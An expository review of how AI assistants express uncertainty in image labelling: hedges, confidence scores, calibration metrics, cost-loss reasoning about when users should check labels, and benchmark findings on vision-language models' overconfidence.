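# Hedged answers from AI assistants and users' trust in image classification

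## Hedges, confidence and calibration in image labelling

Image classification means naming what a picture shows. Some programs pick from a fixed list of labels, while AI assistants write a sentence. Both get some labels wrong, and the person who asked often cannot tell which. One remedy is to mark a label, in words or numbers, as possibly mistaken. Researchers have studied whether people who see such a mark still trust the label, whether they accept it or check it, and whether they end up right more often.

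Take a photo of a wet brown animal, half under water, in bad light. An assistant could answer in any of these ways:

- "This is an otter."
- "I'm not sure, but I think this is an otter."
- "Otter (70%)."

The answers give the same animal with different degrees of doubt. The words "I'm not sure, but I think" are a *hedge*, wording that marks an answer as possibly wrong. The 70% is a *confidence score*, a number that represents the probability that a label is right.

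Hedges are vaguer than numbers, partly by design. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) cites the linguist George Lakoff's 1973 argument that categories have blurry edges and that hedges make a statement fuzzier or less fuzzy. The researchers showed native speakers of seven languages AI answers ranging from very doubtful to very sure, and asked for a lower and an upper bound on how confident the AI seemed. English speakers' bounds were 23 percentage points apart on average. Italian and Hindi speakers read the most doubtful phrases as more confident than the other groups did. Two people can therefore read "I think this is an otter" and infer different probabilities that the label is right.

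### Where scores and hedges come from

A classifier in the narrow sense is a neural network with a fixed list of labels. For each picture it computes one raw number per label, and a formula called softmax turns the raw numbers into positive scores that add up to 1:

score of label k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_k is the raw number for label k, and the sum runs over the whole list. If the list holds only otter, beaver and mink, with raw numbers 2, 1 and 0, their scores are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Otter has the highest score, so it is the *Top-1 prediction*, and the model's confidence is usually defined as that score, 0.67, as in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017).

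The arithmetic doesn't guarantee that otter has a 0.67 probability of being right. Doubling the raw numbers to 4, 2 and 0 raises otter's score to 0.87 without changing the ranking. The size of the raw numbers depends on training, which can make them too large. That is why Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) use the term "pseudo-probability" in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*.

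Their experiment also shows that a designer can use the scores in several ways. Some participants saw the top label with its score, some saw the top ten, and others saw a *prediction set*, a list of labels whose length varies by image so that it contains the right label at a chosen rate, here 95%. The guarantee covers images like those the researchers used to tune the method, but not *out-of-distribution images*, such as heavily blurred ones.

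A *vision-language model*, by contrast, takes images and text as input and answers in text. It writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. It has no built-in list of animals. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o and four open models on a standard set of photos with 1,000 labels. They had to convert the models' free-text answers into labels before marking them, and the models sometimes wrote a name that was not among the 1,000 even when the prompt listed them all.

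No single number is the obvious measure of a model's confidence. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) averages the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. This takes little compute, but it needs access to the model's internals, and it measures how strongly the model favoured those particular words. A model may split its probability between "otter" and "river otter" when either label would be acceptable. Another method is to ask the model the same question many times and count how often it gives the same answer. A third is to ask for *verbalized confidence*, a phrase or percentage that the model writes as part of its output.

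An assistant generates its stated confidence as text, like the rest of its answer, and no step copies the probability of "otter" into that text. The two will agree if training has made them agree, and there is decent evidence that often it hasn't. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, searched the written reasoning of a small vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-4B, for phrases such as "wait" and "let me recheck". They cut the text just before each phrase and again after the sentence that followed, and elicited a confidence score at both points. In 78.5% of cases the score changed by 0.02 or less, and there was no systematic drop. Scores from a related model with extra calibration training changed more, but also showed no systematic drop. Both models have four billion parameters and were working on visual reasoning problems, so larger assistants naming animals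 may do better.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether each model uses hedges such as "probably" with a consistent meaning of its own, even if it differs from ours. They gave text questions to 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and computed each model's average internal confidence for each hedge it used. They measured internal confidence as the share of resampled answers that did not contradict the original. These averages were fairly stable within one set of questions but shifted between sets, and the averages for different hedges were so close that a reader could learn little from which hedge a model chose.

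### Trust, reliance and verification

*Trust* is a user's attitude that the system is dependable. Researchers usually measure it with ratings, such as agreement with a statement on a five-point scale. *Reliance* is what the user does with the answer.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies and identifies two common measures of reliance. The agreement fraction is how often the user's final answer matches the AI's. When pictures are easy, it overstates reliance on the AI, because someone who would have answered "otter" anyway counts as agreeing. The switch fraction is how often users change their first answer after seeing the AI's advice. Measuring it requires recording that first answer, so most of the studies had people decide, look at the advice and decide again.

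Switch fractions from different papers are not always comparable. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) counts only the cases where the user and the AI disagreed at first. If a user initially disagrees with the assistant on 4 photos out of 10 and switches to its answer on 2 of them, the switch fraction is 50% by this definition, but 20% if all 10 photos are counted.

*Verification* means checking an answer against another source before acting on it. With a photo, that might mean opening a field guide or asking a friend. Online studies log whether people open a link or run a search, and they mostly don't. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), users hovered over or clicked an assistant's references less than 25% of the time on every platform, while their satisfaction stayed high. Chat logs reveal less about verification. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals,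 Evidence, and Context*, sorted users' replies into accepting, checking ("Are you sure?") and challenging (offering a correction). The logs don't record clicks or browsing, so a user who looked the answer up elsewhere and moved on without saying so would count as accepting.

Trust, reliance and verification don't move together, so one measure can't stand in for the others. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people medical answers from GPT-4o-mini with different displays of uncertainty. Shading the uncertain words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, with no significant drop in checking. Scoring each reasoning step did not change agreement, but it reduced the share of questions on which people opened a link from 56% to 32%. Trust ratings at the end did not differ between the groups, so a questionnaire alone would have missed both effects.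 In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students called AI terrible at maths but used it anyway, one of them because there was nobody else to ask at two in the morning.

None of these measures shows whether the user was right to rely on the answer, which a researcher can judge only by knowing what the animal was. *Overreliance* is accepting a wrong answer, such as "otter" for a mink, and *underreliance* is rejecting a correct one. Raees and Papangelis report an objection to simply counting these cases. A user who already thought the mink was an otter before seeing the AI's answer would be counted as overreliant, although the advice changed nothing. The stricter alternative includes only cases where the user and the AI initially disagreed, and measures how often users switch when the AI is right and how often they keep their own answer when it is wrong.

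The most important measure is *joint accuracy*, the share of final answers that are right when a person decides with AI advice. Suppose a model labels 86 of 100 pictures correctly and the user accepts every label. Joint accuracy is then 86%, with 14 cases of overreliance and no underreliance. To do better, the user has to reject some of the 14 wrong labels without rejecting too many of the 86 correct ones. Apart from the picture itself, the user's main clue is the doubt expressed with each label.

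### Calibration

That clue is worth something only if the doubt matches the errors. *Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and accuracy: of 100 labels that a model gives at 80%, about 80 should be right. In symbols, where P̂ is the confidence, Ŷ the model's label and Y the true one, Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1.

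With a finite pile of pictures nobody can check every p separately. So researchers sort the labels into groups of similar confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and average the gaps, with larger groups counting for more. The result is the *expected calibration error*:

ECE = Σ over groups of (group size / total) × |accuracy − confidence|

Now let three imaginary models label the same 100 pictures. Each gets 86 right, and they differ only in the confidence they attach.

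| Model | Confidence | Right labels | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% on 80 pictures, 50% on 20 | 76 of the 80, 10 of the 20 | 0.80 × \|0.95 − 0.95\| + 0.20 × \|0.50 − 0.50\| = 0 |
| B | 95% on all 100 | 86 | 1.00 × \|0.86 − 0.95\| = 0.09 |
| C | 86% on all 100 | 86 | 1.00 × \|0.86 − 0.86\| = 0 |

The formula detects Model B's nine-point overconfidence and gives Models A and C a perfect score of zero. But a user of Model A knows to be wary of 20 particular pictures, which include 10 of the 14 errors. A user of Model C knows that about one label in seven is wrong but not which ones, and checking 20 labels at random would find only about three errors.

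Subtracting nine points from each of Model B's confidence scores is enough to turn it into Model C, which has a perfect calibration score but gives the user no new information. Ferdous makes the same point about real systems, where rescaling a signal that hardly varies cannot recover information that was never in it.

Model C lacks *discrimination*, the ability of confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) explains it as the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong label in which the right label has the higher confidence, with ties counting half. The AUROC is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing.

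Each of our models has 86 × 14 = 1,204 such pairs. For Model A, the right label has the higher confidence in 76 × 10 = 760 pairs and the wrong label in 40. The other 404 are ties (76 × 4 at 95% and 10 × 10 at 50%). Counting each tie as half, Model A scores (760 + 202) / 1,204, or about 0.80. Models B and C both score 0.5 because all their pairs are ties.

A model can also rank its labels well but be poorly calibrated. If Model A gave 60% confidence where it now gives 95%, and 40% where it now gives 50%, the order of its labels would not change. Its AUROC would therefore stay at 0.80, but its expected calibration error would rise to 0.30. Users who had learned to compare the numbers with one another would do fine with this model, but those who read each number as the chance that a label is correct would be far too suspicious of its best labels.

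Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, separate the two ideas with an example nearly identical to Model C, a model that is right 60% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.6. Real systems come close to this. In *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction*, Sinhal, Sinhal and colleagues (2026) asked the medical model MedGemma to label patches of bowel tissue and write a confidence from 0 to 100. It wrote the same number on 96% of them, with an AUROC of about 0.5, although a restructured prompt produced more useful numbers from the same model. Yang and colleagues point out that a subtler version is possible, in which a model reaches a low calibration error by learning how often it is right on easy and hard questions in general, without detecting whether it misread a particular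 image.

The calibration error also depends on how the pictures are grouped. If all 100 pictures are in one group, any model that labels 86 of them correctly with an average confidence of 86% scores zero, however its confidence varies between individual pictures. A low calibration error is therefore weak evidence that a user can tell good labels from bad.

The same test applies to doubt expressed in words. Suppose Model A gives no numbers, states its 80 confident labels flatly and puts "I'm not sure, but" before the other 20. Half of the hedged labels are wrong, compared with 5% of the flat ones, so the hedge appears on 71% of the wrong labels and 12% of the right ones. Model C would have to hedge every label or none, and as Yona and colleagues note, a hedge on everything gives no signal about any single answer.

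Language models' unprompted hedges are much closer to C than to A, at least on text questions. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2% of the time, and the AUROC was 0.56. A user who trusted every unhedged answer would have accepted three quarters of the wrong ones.

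## What a hedge should do to a user's decision

How much those missed errors matter depends on how much a mistake would harm the user and how much trouble it is to check. Weather forecasters have long used the *cost-loss model* for this trade-off, which *Predictability and economic value* traces to Ångström's work in 1922. A person who faces possible bad weather can pay a fixed cost for protection, or do nothing and risk a larger loss. According to Palmer and Richardson (2014) in *Decisions, decisions…!*, the person should act if the loss multiplied by the probability of bad weather is more than the cost of protection. If protection costs a tenth of the loss, it is worth acting whenever the chance of bad weather is above 10%.

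The same reasoning works for labels, with a wrong label as the bad weather and a check as the protection. Let p be the probability that the label is right, L the cost of acting on a wrong one, and c the cost of a check that always finds the truth. Accepting the label costs (1 − p)L on average and checking it costs c, so the user should check when

(1 − p)L > c, which is the same as p < 1 − c/L.

If accepting a wrong label is 10 times as bad for the user as having to check one, the user should check any label with less than a 90% chance of being right. That includes a label with an 86% chance, even though it is probably right.

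### What the hedges save

In the example of 100 pictures, Model A states 80 labels without hedging and gets 76 right. It hedges the other 20 and gets 10 right. A strategy's average penalty is the number of checks plus 10 times the number of errors left after checking, divided by 100. CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, uses the same formula for the cost of relying on a forecasting system.

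| Strategy | Checks | Cost per picture if checks catch every error | Cost per picture if checks catch half the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every label | 0 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Check every label | 100 | 1.00 | 1.70 |
| Check only hedged labels, Model A's hedges | 20 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Check only hedged labels, 20 hedges at random | 20 | 1.32 | 1.46 |

If checks are perfect, Model A's hedges cut the cost to 0.60, because 20 checks find 10 of the 14 errors. If the same number of hedges were placed at random, the user would find about three errors, at a cost of 1.32. That is slightly better than accepting every label, but ignoring the random hedges and checking every label would lower the cost to 1.00.

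Palmer and Richardson measure a forecast's value on a scale where 0 is the better of always acting and never acting, and 1 is a perfect forecast. With perfect hedges, our user would check only the 14 wrong labels, for 0.14 per picture. Model A's hedges therefore score (1.00 − 0.60) / (1.00 − 0.14), or about 0.47. The random hedges score −0.37, so a user would be better off without them.

Calibration also lowers the user's cost. Model B reports 95% confidence for every label, which is above the threshold, so a user who believes it checks nothing and incurs a cost of 1.40. Model C reports the calibrated figure of 86%, so its user checks everything, at a cost of 1.00. Correcting the number saves 0.40 even though it doesn't identify the bad labels. Knowing which labels are doubtful, as Model A's user does, saves another 0.40.

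Whether a user should act on a hedge depends on the stakes. If a wrong label is less than twice as bad as having to check, even a coin-flip label isn't worth checking, and the user should ignore the hedges. If it is more than 20 times as bad, as it may be when judging whether a mushroom is edible, the user should check the flat labels as well, since one in twenty is wrong. Model A's hedges change a sensible user's behaviour only between those limits. Palmer and Richardson show the same limitation in forecasts of rain over Europe in the summer of 2014. A single yes-or-no forecast had no value for users whose precautions were very cheap or very expensive relative to the loss, while forecasts with probabilities helped a much wider range of users. By analogy, a graded confidence score should help more people than a single stock hedge, provided the grades reflect real differences in the model's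 confidence.

### What the user can add

Real checks sometimes fail, and people get tired of making them. *PA-User* (2026), a computer simulation of readers who accept, verify or discard online material, includes both problems. Each check uses some of a limited budget of effort and identifies the material's source with 92% accuracy. The simulated readers also weigh the stakes, which the simulation sets at 0.95 for medicine and 0.20 for casual explanations, and they accept everything when the stakes are zero.

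If a check catches only a share d of the errors, it prevents an average loss of (1 − p)dL instead of (1 − p)L, so the threshold falls to 1 − c/(dL). When checks catch half the errors, our user's threshold drops from 90% to 80%. Checking everything now costs 1.70, more than accepting everything. But Model A's hedged labels are right only half the time, well below the new threshold, and checking only those lowers the cost to 1.10. The worse the user is at checking, the more it matters that the hedges mark the pictures most likely to be mislabeled.

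In many experiments, participants have nothing to check the AI's label against, so they can only accept it or use their own. They should use their own when it is more likely to be right. Half of Model A's hedged labels are right. A user who would get 40% of those pictures right alone would do better to accept all the hedged labels, while a naturalist who would get 80% right should override them.

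*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses this comparison to score people. It defines the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI. It then compares the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and always sides with whoever is more likely to be right. A person can fall short of this ideal by siding with the AI too often or too rarely (reliance loss), or by siding with it the right number of times but on the wrong pictures (discrimination loss).

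An invented case shows the difference. Suppose a user labels the 100 pictures before seeing Model A's labels, and the two disagree on 40:

| Pictures | Number | Model right | User right |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree | 60 | 58 | 58 |
| They disagree, model hedged | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| They disagree, model flat | 25 | 23 | 2 |

Alone, the model gets 86 right and the user gets 70. An ideal decision-maker whose only clue is the hedge would keep the user's label on the 15 hedged disagreements, take the model's on the other 25, and get 91. A user who also follows the model in 25 of the 40 disagreements, but chooses them at random, gets about 80 right, fewer than the model alone. This user relies on the model exactly as often as the ideal decision-maker does, so the entire gap of 11 labels is discrimination loss. Someone who always deferred to the model would get 86, and that gap of 5 would be entirely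 reliance loss.

So a hedge could reduce reliance to exactly the right level and still leave people with worse answers. An experiment that reported only how often people followed the AI would not show this. Guo, Wu and colleagues were responding to a related puzzle in published studies. Human-AI teams often did worse than the AI alone, which looks like underreliance, but researchers who counted the mistakes found that most of the lost performance came from people accepting wrong advice.

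### How people turn phrases into probabilities

The accept-or-check rule needs a probability, and "I'm not sure, but I think" doesn't contain one, so the reader has to estimate it. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, define the perceived decisiveness of a claim as the probability a reader would give it from the wording alone. They call an answer faithful when its decisiveness matches the model's internal confidence, and their score penalises unnecessary hedges as well as missing ones. Faithfulness protects the user only if the model's confidence is low on the labels it gets wrong, because a model that is certain the mink is an otter, and says so without hedging, still gets a perfect score.

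The classic evidence on how readers turn a hedge into a number comes from intelligence analysis. In March 1951 a CIA office wrote of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet Union would attack Yugoslavia that year. Sherman Kent, who helped run the office, took the phrase to mean about 65%. When he asked members of the office's board, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, according to an account by Andrew and Michael Mauboussin that Collins (2018) quotes in *How likely is “likely”?*. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent (1964) argued for consistently using a few key expressions of odds. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark surveyed the vocabulary and found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement on other expressions.

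Later research has mostly confirmed this. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a systematic review, found 24 studies that asked people to put numbers on a total of 145 probability phrases. "Rare" averaged 10% and "very likely" 84%, but answers varied widely both within and between studies.

Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, collected ratings for the kind of hedges that AI models write. They had GPT-5, Grok-3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro phrase answers at five levels of confidence, and paid online workers to rate how confident each of 10,000 sentences sounded, from 0 to 100. Each sentence had five raters. Some of their examples:

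| Wording of the answer | Range of the five ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm positive that …" | 85–95 | 90 |
| Flat statement, no hedge | 70–85 | 78 |
| "I would say …" | 55–70 | 62 |
| "If I recall correctly, it might have been …" | 45–65 | 55 |

Surprisingly, raters judged that the flat statement expressed 78% confidence, only 16 points more than "I would say". A user with our 90% threshold who took these ratings literally would check both flat and hedged labels, so the hedge would make no difference. In practice, people may accept a flat answer without checking it, because rating how confident a sentence sounds is a different task from deciding whether to act on it.

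The dataset also understates how much readers differ. Tao and colleagues showed the raters sample scores in the instructions, such as 60 for an answer with "I believe". They then discarded ratings far from the average for each confidence level, leaving 12,762 of 50,000. They acknowledge that one person could reasonably read "I believe the answer is apple" as 30% and another as 70%.

Terranova and colleagues kept more of the disagreement among raters. For about 11% of their sentences, the raters' probability ranges did not join into a single range. One unusual rater was often the cause, but English speakers were split on "I guess d" and "There's a chance this is correct". Japanese speakers split over sentences with two hedges, such as "I can't assert it, but it may be a" (translated). Some seemed to read the double hedge as close to zero confidence and others as ordinary doubt. "I'm not sure,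 but I think" is also a double hedge.

Whether the spread does harm depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 90%, a reader who takes "I would say" to mean 55% and one who takes it to mean 70% will both check the label. With a threshold of 60%, which applies when a wrong label is two and a half times as bad as having to check, the first reader will check and the second will accept the label.

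The probability people read into a hedge also depends on context. "Likely" usually means around 70%, according to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*. But in *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional forecasters took it to mean 50% or less, and one of them put it at 8 slopes in 100, possibly because even a 10% chance of an avalanche counts as high. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, the perceived base rate, or how common people think something is, partly explains such shifts. If the same is true of image classification, "I think it's an otter" will sound more probable to someone who sees otters every week than to someone who has never heard of one in the area.

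Several organisations have tables of official meanings for words such as "likely", but the tables don't help much. "Likely" means 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), 66–100% for the UN's climate panel and 60–90% for NATO. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that people's readings matched the climate panel's table poorly, and only slightly better when they had the table in front of them. Readers also took high probabilities as lower than intended and low ones as higher. *Verbal probabilities* found the same for "almost no chance" and "almost certainly" in a test of official US intelligence guidelines. For image labels, this would make a well-founded flat answer and a doubtful one sound more alike than they should.

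Most reviews find that individuals are fairly consistent with themselves, even though they differ from one another. A regular user could learn how often one assistant is right when it says "I think", if the assistant used the phrase consistently. Liu and Cohan's results suggest that models don't hedge consistently, at least from one set of questions to another.

### Whose doubt it is, and which way round

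Hedges also carry information that no single probability captures. Lakoff's account was about categories with blurry edges, as in "it's a sort of otter." The hedge in "I think it's an otter" instead weakens the speaker's commitment to the claim. Terranova and colleagues take this second idea from the linguist Bruce Fraser, who describes hedges as a way for speakers to show how far they commit to a statement being true.

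Psychologists distinguish doubt that comes from a person's lack of knowledge from doubt that comes from the world, and the grammatical subject of a hedge is a cue to which one is meant. "I'm not sure" suggests that the assistant doesn't know enough about animals to identify the one in the photo, while "It's not clear" suggests that the photo is too dark for anyone to tell.

The two phrases could convey the same probability but call for different checks. The user should ask a friend or open a field guide if the assistant is the problem, but take another picture if the photo is the problem, because a field guide won't help much then. Under the rule, the wording affects which check is likely to catch the error.

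The speaker's expertise also seems to matter. In experiments with human forecasters, readers thought experts more knowledgeable when they said "I am almost certain" than when they said "it is almost certain". The reverse was true for novices. Neither result necessarily applies to an AI assistant, which some users regard as an expert and others as a novice. One experiment with text questions has compared first-person hedges with impersonal ones.

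A designer who gives an exact number must still choose how to frame it. *Positive framing* gives the chance that a label is right, such as 70%, and *negative framing* gives the chance that it is wrong, 30%. The two are equivalent under the rule, but a reader may respond to them differently. Wording about error draws attention to that possibility, so someone who was about to accept the label may stop to think of alternatives. This could improve decisions or just make people suspicious of good labels. An experiment with blind users compared the two framings for image captions.

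### How many hedges are too many

For a user with a 90% threshold, an ideal assistant would hedge every label with more than a 10% chance of being wrong, even though most of those labels could be right. Roulston and Smith illustrate this in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* with Aesop's shepherd boy. When six villagers run up the hill, they lose an hour each, worth $60 in total, and a wolf would take three sheep worth $600. The ratio of $60 to $600 is 10%, as in our example, so the boy should cry wolf whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10%, and up to 90% of his alarms could be false. The villagers in the fable stopped responding when about two thirds of the alarms had been false.

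Hedges would have the same problem if users got tired of checking labels that turned out to be correct and started skipping some of the hedged ones. The cost per picture is 0.60 when users check all of Model A's hedged labels, 1.00 when they check half, and 1.40 when they check none. When users check only half, hedges have no advantage over checking every label.

Roulston and Smith propose warning less often. They assume that people's willingness to respond rises in step with the warning threshold, and that forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. When protection costs little, the best threshold is then about 58%, far above the one the standard rule gives. They note that Britain's severe weather service used a 60% threshold for its early warnings. The result depends heavily on those assumptions, and they acknowledge that the link between false alarms and compliance is poorly understood.

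There is a real argument against hedging every label that might be wrong, but hedging less often also has a drawback. An assistant that hedged only when an error was more likely than not would state a label with a 40% chance of being wrong without any caveat, and a user with a lot at stake would want to know about that risk. If the assistant instead showed a confidence score beside each label, it would not have to choose when to hedge, because users could apply their own thresholds. This would work only if the scores were calibrated and users read them.

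### Predictions for the experiments

If hedges tend to fall on wrong labels, people who see them should accept fewer wrong labels and only slightly fewer right ones. With Model A, a user who checks only the hedged labels would check 71% of the wrong labels and 12% of the right ones instead of accepting them on sight. If the hedges were random, the user would check 20% of each. If hedges merely make people warier, acceptance should drop by similar amounts for right and wrong labels, as it would with random hedges.

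A hedge should raise joint accuracy only when people have a reliable way to check the answer or relevant knowledge of their own. Participants who can't look anything up, and who know less about the animals than the model does even on pictures it is unsure about, should gain nothing from a well-placed hedge. They may become less accurate by acting on it. Hedges should therefore help more in experiments that give people a search engine than in experiments where they can only guess.

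Misplaced hedges are likely to do harm. If all 20 of Model A's hedges fell on correct labels, a user who checked those 20 labels would find no errors and still act on all 14 wrong ones. The cost would be 1.60 per picture, compared with 1.40 for accepting every label. Where users can't check, misplaced hedges are likely to lower joint accuracy, because people will replace correct labels with wrong guesses of their own.

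## Whether image models' stated confidence matches their accuracy

Hedges help only if they tend to accompany wrong labels. Researchers can test this without users by showing a model pictures with known labels, recording its confidence in each answer, and comparing that confidence with its accuracy.

### Correcting a classifier's scores

In 2017 Guo and colleagues found that modern image classifiers were overconfident, while networks from a decade earlier had been fairly well calibrated. Their remedy, *temperature scaling*, divides every raw number by the same constant T, the temperature, before softmax turns the raw numbers into scores:

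score of label k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A temperature above 1 shrinks the differences between the raw numbers and so lowers the top score. A temperature below 1 raises it.

To choose T, designers set aside some labelled pictures that the model did not train on. Suppose there are 100, and the model's raw numbers for each are 4, 2 and 0. Its top score is always 0.87, but the top label is right on only 67 of the pictures. The designers can try several temperatures:

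| T | Raw numbers divided by T | Top score | Top score minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 2, 0 | 0.87 | +0.20 |
| 1.5 | 2.67, 1.33, 0 | 0.75 | +0.08 |
| 2 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 4 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.51 | −0.16 |

A temperature (T) of 2 makes confidence match accuracy. In practice, the raw numbers vary from picture to picture, so designers pick the T that gives the true labels the highest probability overall. Dividing the raw numbers by T never changes the order of the labels, so the classifier's answers stay the same.

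A single temperature T can't identify which pictures the model has misread, and it may not suit new kinds of picture. Ferdous tried the method on Qwen2-VL-2B, a small vision-language model that labelled clean food photos with 99% accuracy but usually stated a confidence of about 90%. The best temperature for correcting this slight underconfidence was 0.50, which turns 90% into about 99%. It reduced the calibration error on clean photos from 0.090 to 0.002. On very dark photos, where accuracy was 22%, the same correction made the model even more overconfident, and the error rose from 0.650 to 0.756.

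### Stated and internal confidence on bad photos

For each answer, Ferdous's main experiment compared the confidence that the model stated when asked with its internal confidence, the average probability of the tokens in the answer. The test used 100 food photos, each with four possible labels. Ferdous degraded the photos in six ways to imitate flaws in phone photos (compression, motion blur, low light, glare, tilt and loss of resolution), at three levels of severity. With the clean photos, that made 19 conditions and 1,900 answers per model.

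Qwen2-VL-2B's average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% in every condition. Its internal confidence was much better at separating right answers from wrong ones, except in the dark:

| Condition | Accuracy | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, internal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99% | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Severe glare | 87% | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Severe motion blur | 93% | 0.57 | 0.96 |
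| Severe loss of resolution | 92% | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Severe low light | 22% | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The first row is weak evidence, because 99% accuracy on 100 photos means a single wrong answer. The rows for blur and lost resolution have only seven or eight errors each, but the 95% confidence intervals for the two signals don't overlap.

In low light, accuracy fell by 77 percentage points, but stated confidence fell by only 3 and internal confidence by 6. Both stayed high even though most of the labels were wrong, which is worrying for someone with a dim photo of a wet animal. Ferdous recommends checking the photo's quality before giving it to the model.

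The second model, SmolVLM, usually did not give a number when asked for one. The best of three prompts produced a usable confidence score in one of five attempts. Its internal confidence beat chance in every condition, but often not by enough to rule out luck with so few photos.

Both models have about two billion parameters. Ferdous used only one prompt to get Qwen2-VL-2B's stated confidence, and the examples in it may have encouraged the model to keep writing 90%. But larger models have shown a similar weakness. Ferdous cites a 2025 study in which Borszukovszki and colleagues tested GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus on noisy, blurred and compressed images. Calibration error rose as the images got worse, and the models remained overconfident. They were better calibrated when they more often refused to answer.

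Borszukovszki and colleagues had no access to those models' token probabilities, so they couldn't check whether these were a better guide to accuracy than stated confidence. Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Instinct vs. Reflection*, could check this for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and five open models, using multiple-choice questions about images. A model's stated confidence often differed from the probability it gave its chosen option, and could be high even when that probability was low.

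They then combined the signals in a formula fitted on questions with known answers. It uses both kinds of confidence, how closely the two agree, the gap between the two most likely options and how widely the probability is spread. No weight in the formula can be negative, so a rise in any sign of confidence never lowers the score. The combined score was better calibrated than either signal alone and better at predicting errors. A developer could use such a score to decide when an assistant should hedge, without relying on the assistant's statements about itself.

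### Frontier assistants

The newest figures on images for leading assistants range from good to terrible, largely because the tests differ so much in difficulty.

In *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked commercial and open models for a confidence score with each answer. On factual questions about pictures, OpenAI's o3 was right 74% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.085. GPT-4.1 was nearly as accurate, at 67%, but its calibration error was 0.275. The researchers attribute o3's better calibration to its training to reason with images as well as text. o4-mini, which had the same kind of training, did about as well on those questions. But its calibration error rose to 0.388 on one set of visual maths problems, so the benefit was uneven.

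They also gave models identical problems as text and as images. GPT-4.1's error was 0.131 for text and 0.216 for images, and most of the other models showed a similar gap. A model's calibration on text questions may therefore overstate how well calibrated it is on photos.

*WorldVQA* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) is the test closest to naming an animal. Its 3,500 questions ask for the specific name of something in a picture, such as a chestnut shortwing (a bird) or an aircraft. To test calibration, the researchers asked each model for its best guess and a confidence from 0 to 100%.

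| Model | Accuracy in the main test | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.4% | 0.440 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 46.3% | 0.379 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.5% | 0.423 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 23.5% | 0.690 |

Gemini 3 Pro gave confidence scores of at least 95% for over 85% of its answers. Only GPT-5.1 made substantial use of low scores, and it declined to answer 16% of the questions in the main test, compared with 0.6% for Gemini 3 Pro. But accuracy rose less steeply with confidence for GPT-5.1 than for Gemini or Kimi.

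These errors exaggerate how overconfident the models would be on ordinary photos. The researchers first tested five leading models on every question, then removed the questions that all five got right and some of the other easy ones. For 28% of the questions that remained, none of the five had been right. Such selection can make even a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident. For example, an assistant that labels 1,000 pictures at 90% confidence and gets 900 right has a calibration error of 0. If a benchmark drops 800 of the pictures it got right as too easy, the assistant is right on half of the remaining 200, and its calibration error rises to 0.40.

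The strict marking also counted "dog" as wrong for a Bichon Frise, although a user might be happy with that answer, and models often gave only general names for plants and animals. Moonshot AI, which ran the test, also makes Kimi K2.5, the best-calibrated model in it. But the test conditions were much like those a user faces with a photo of an obscure species, where Gemini's 95% would be close to worthless.

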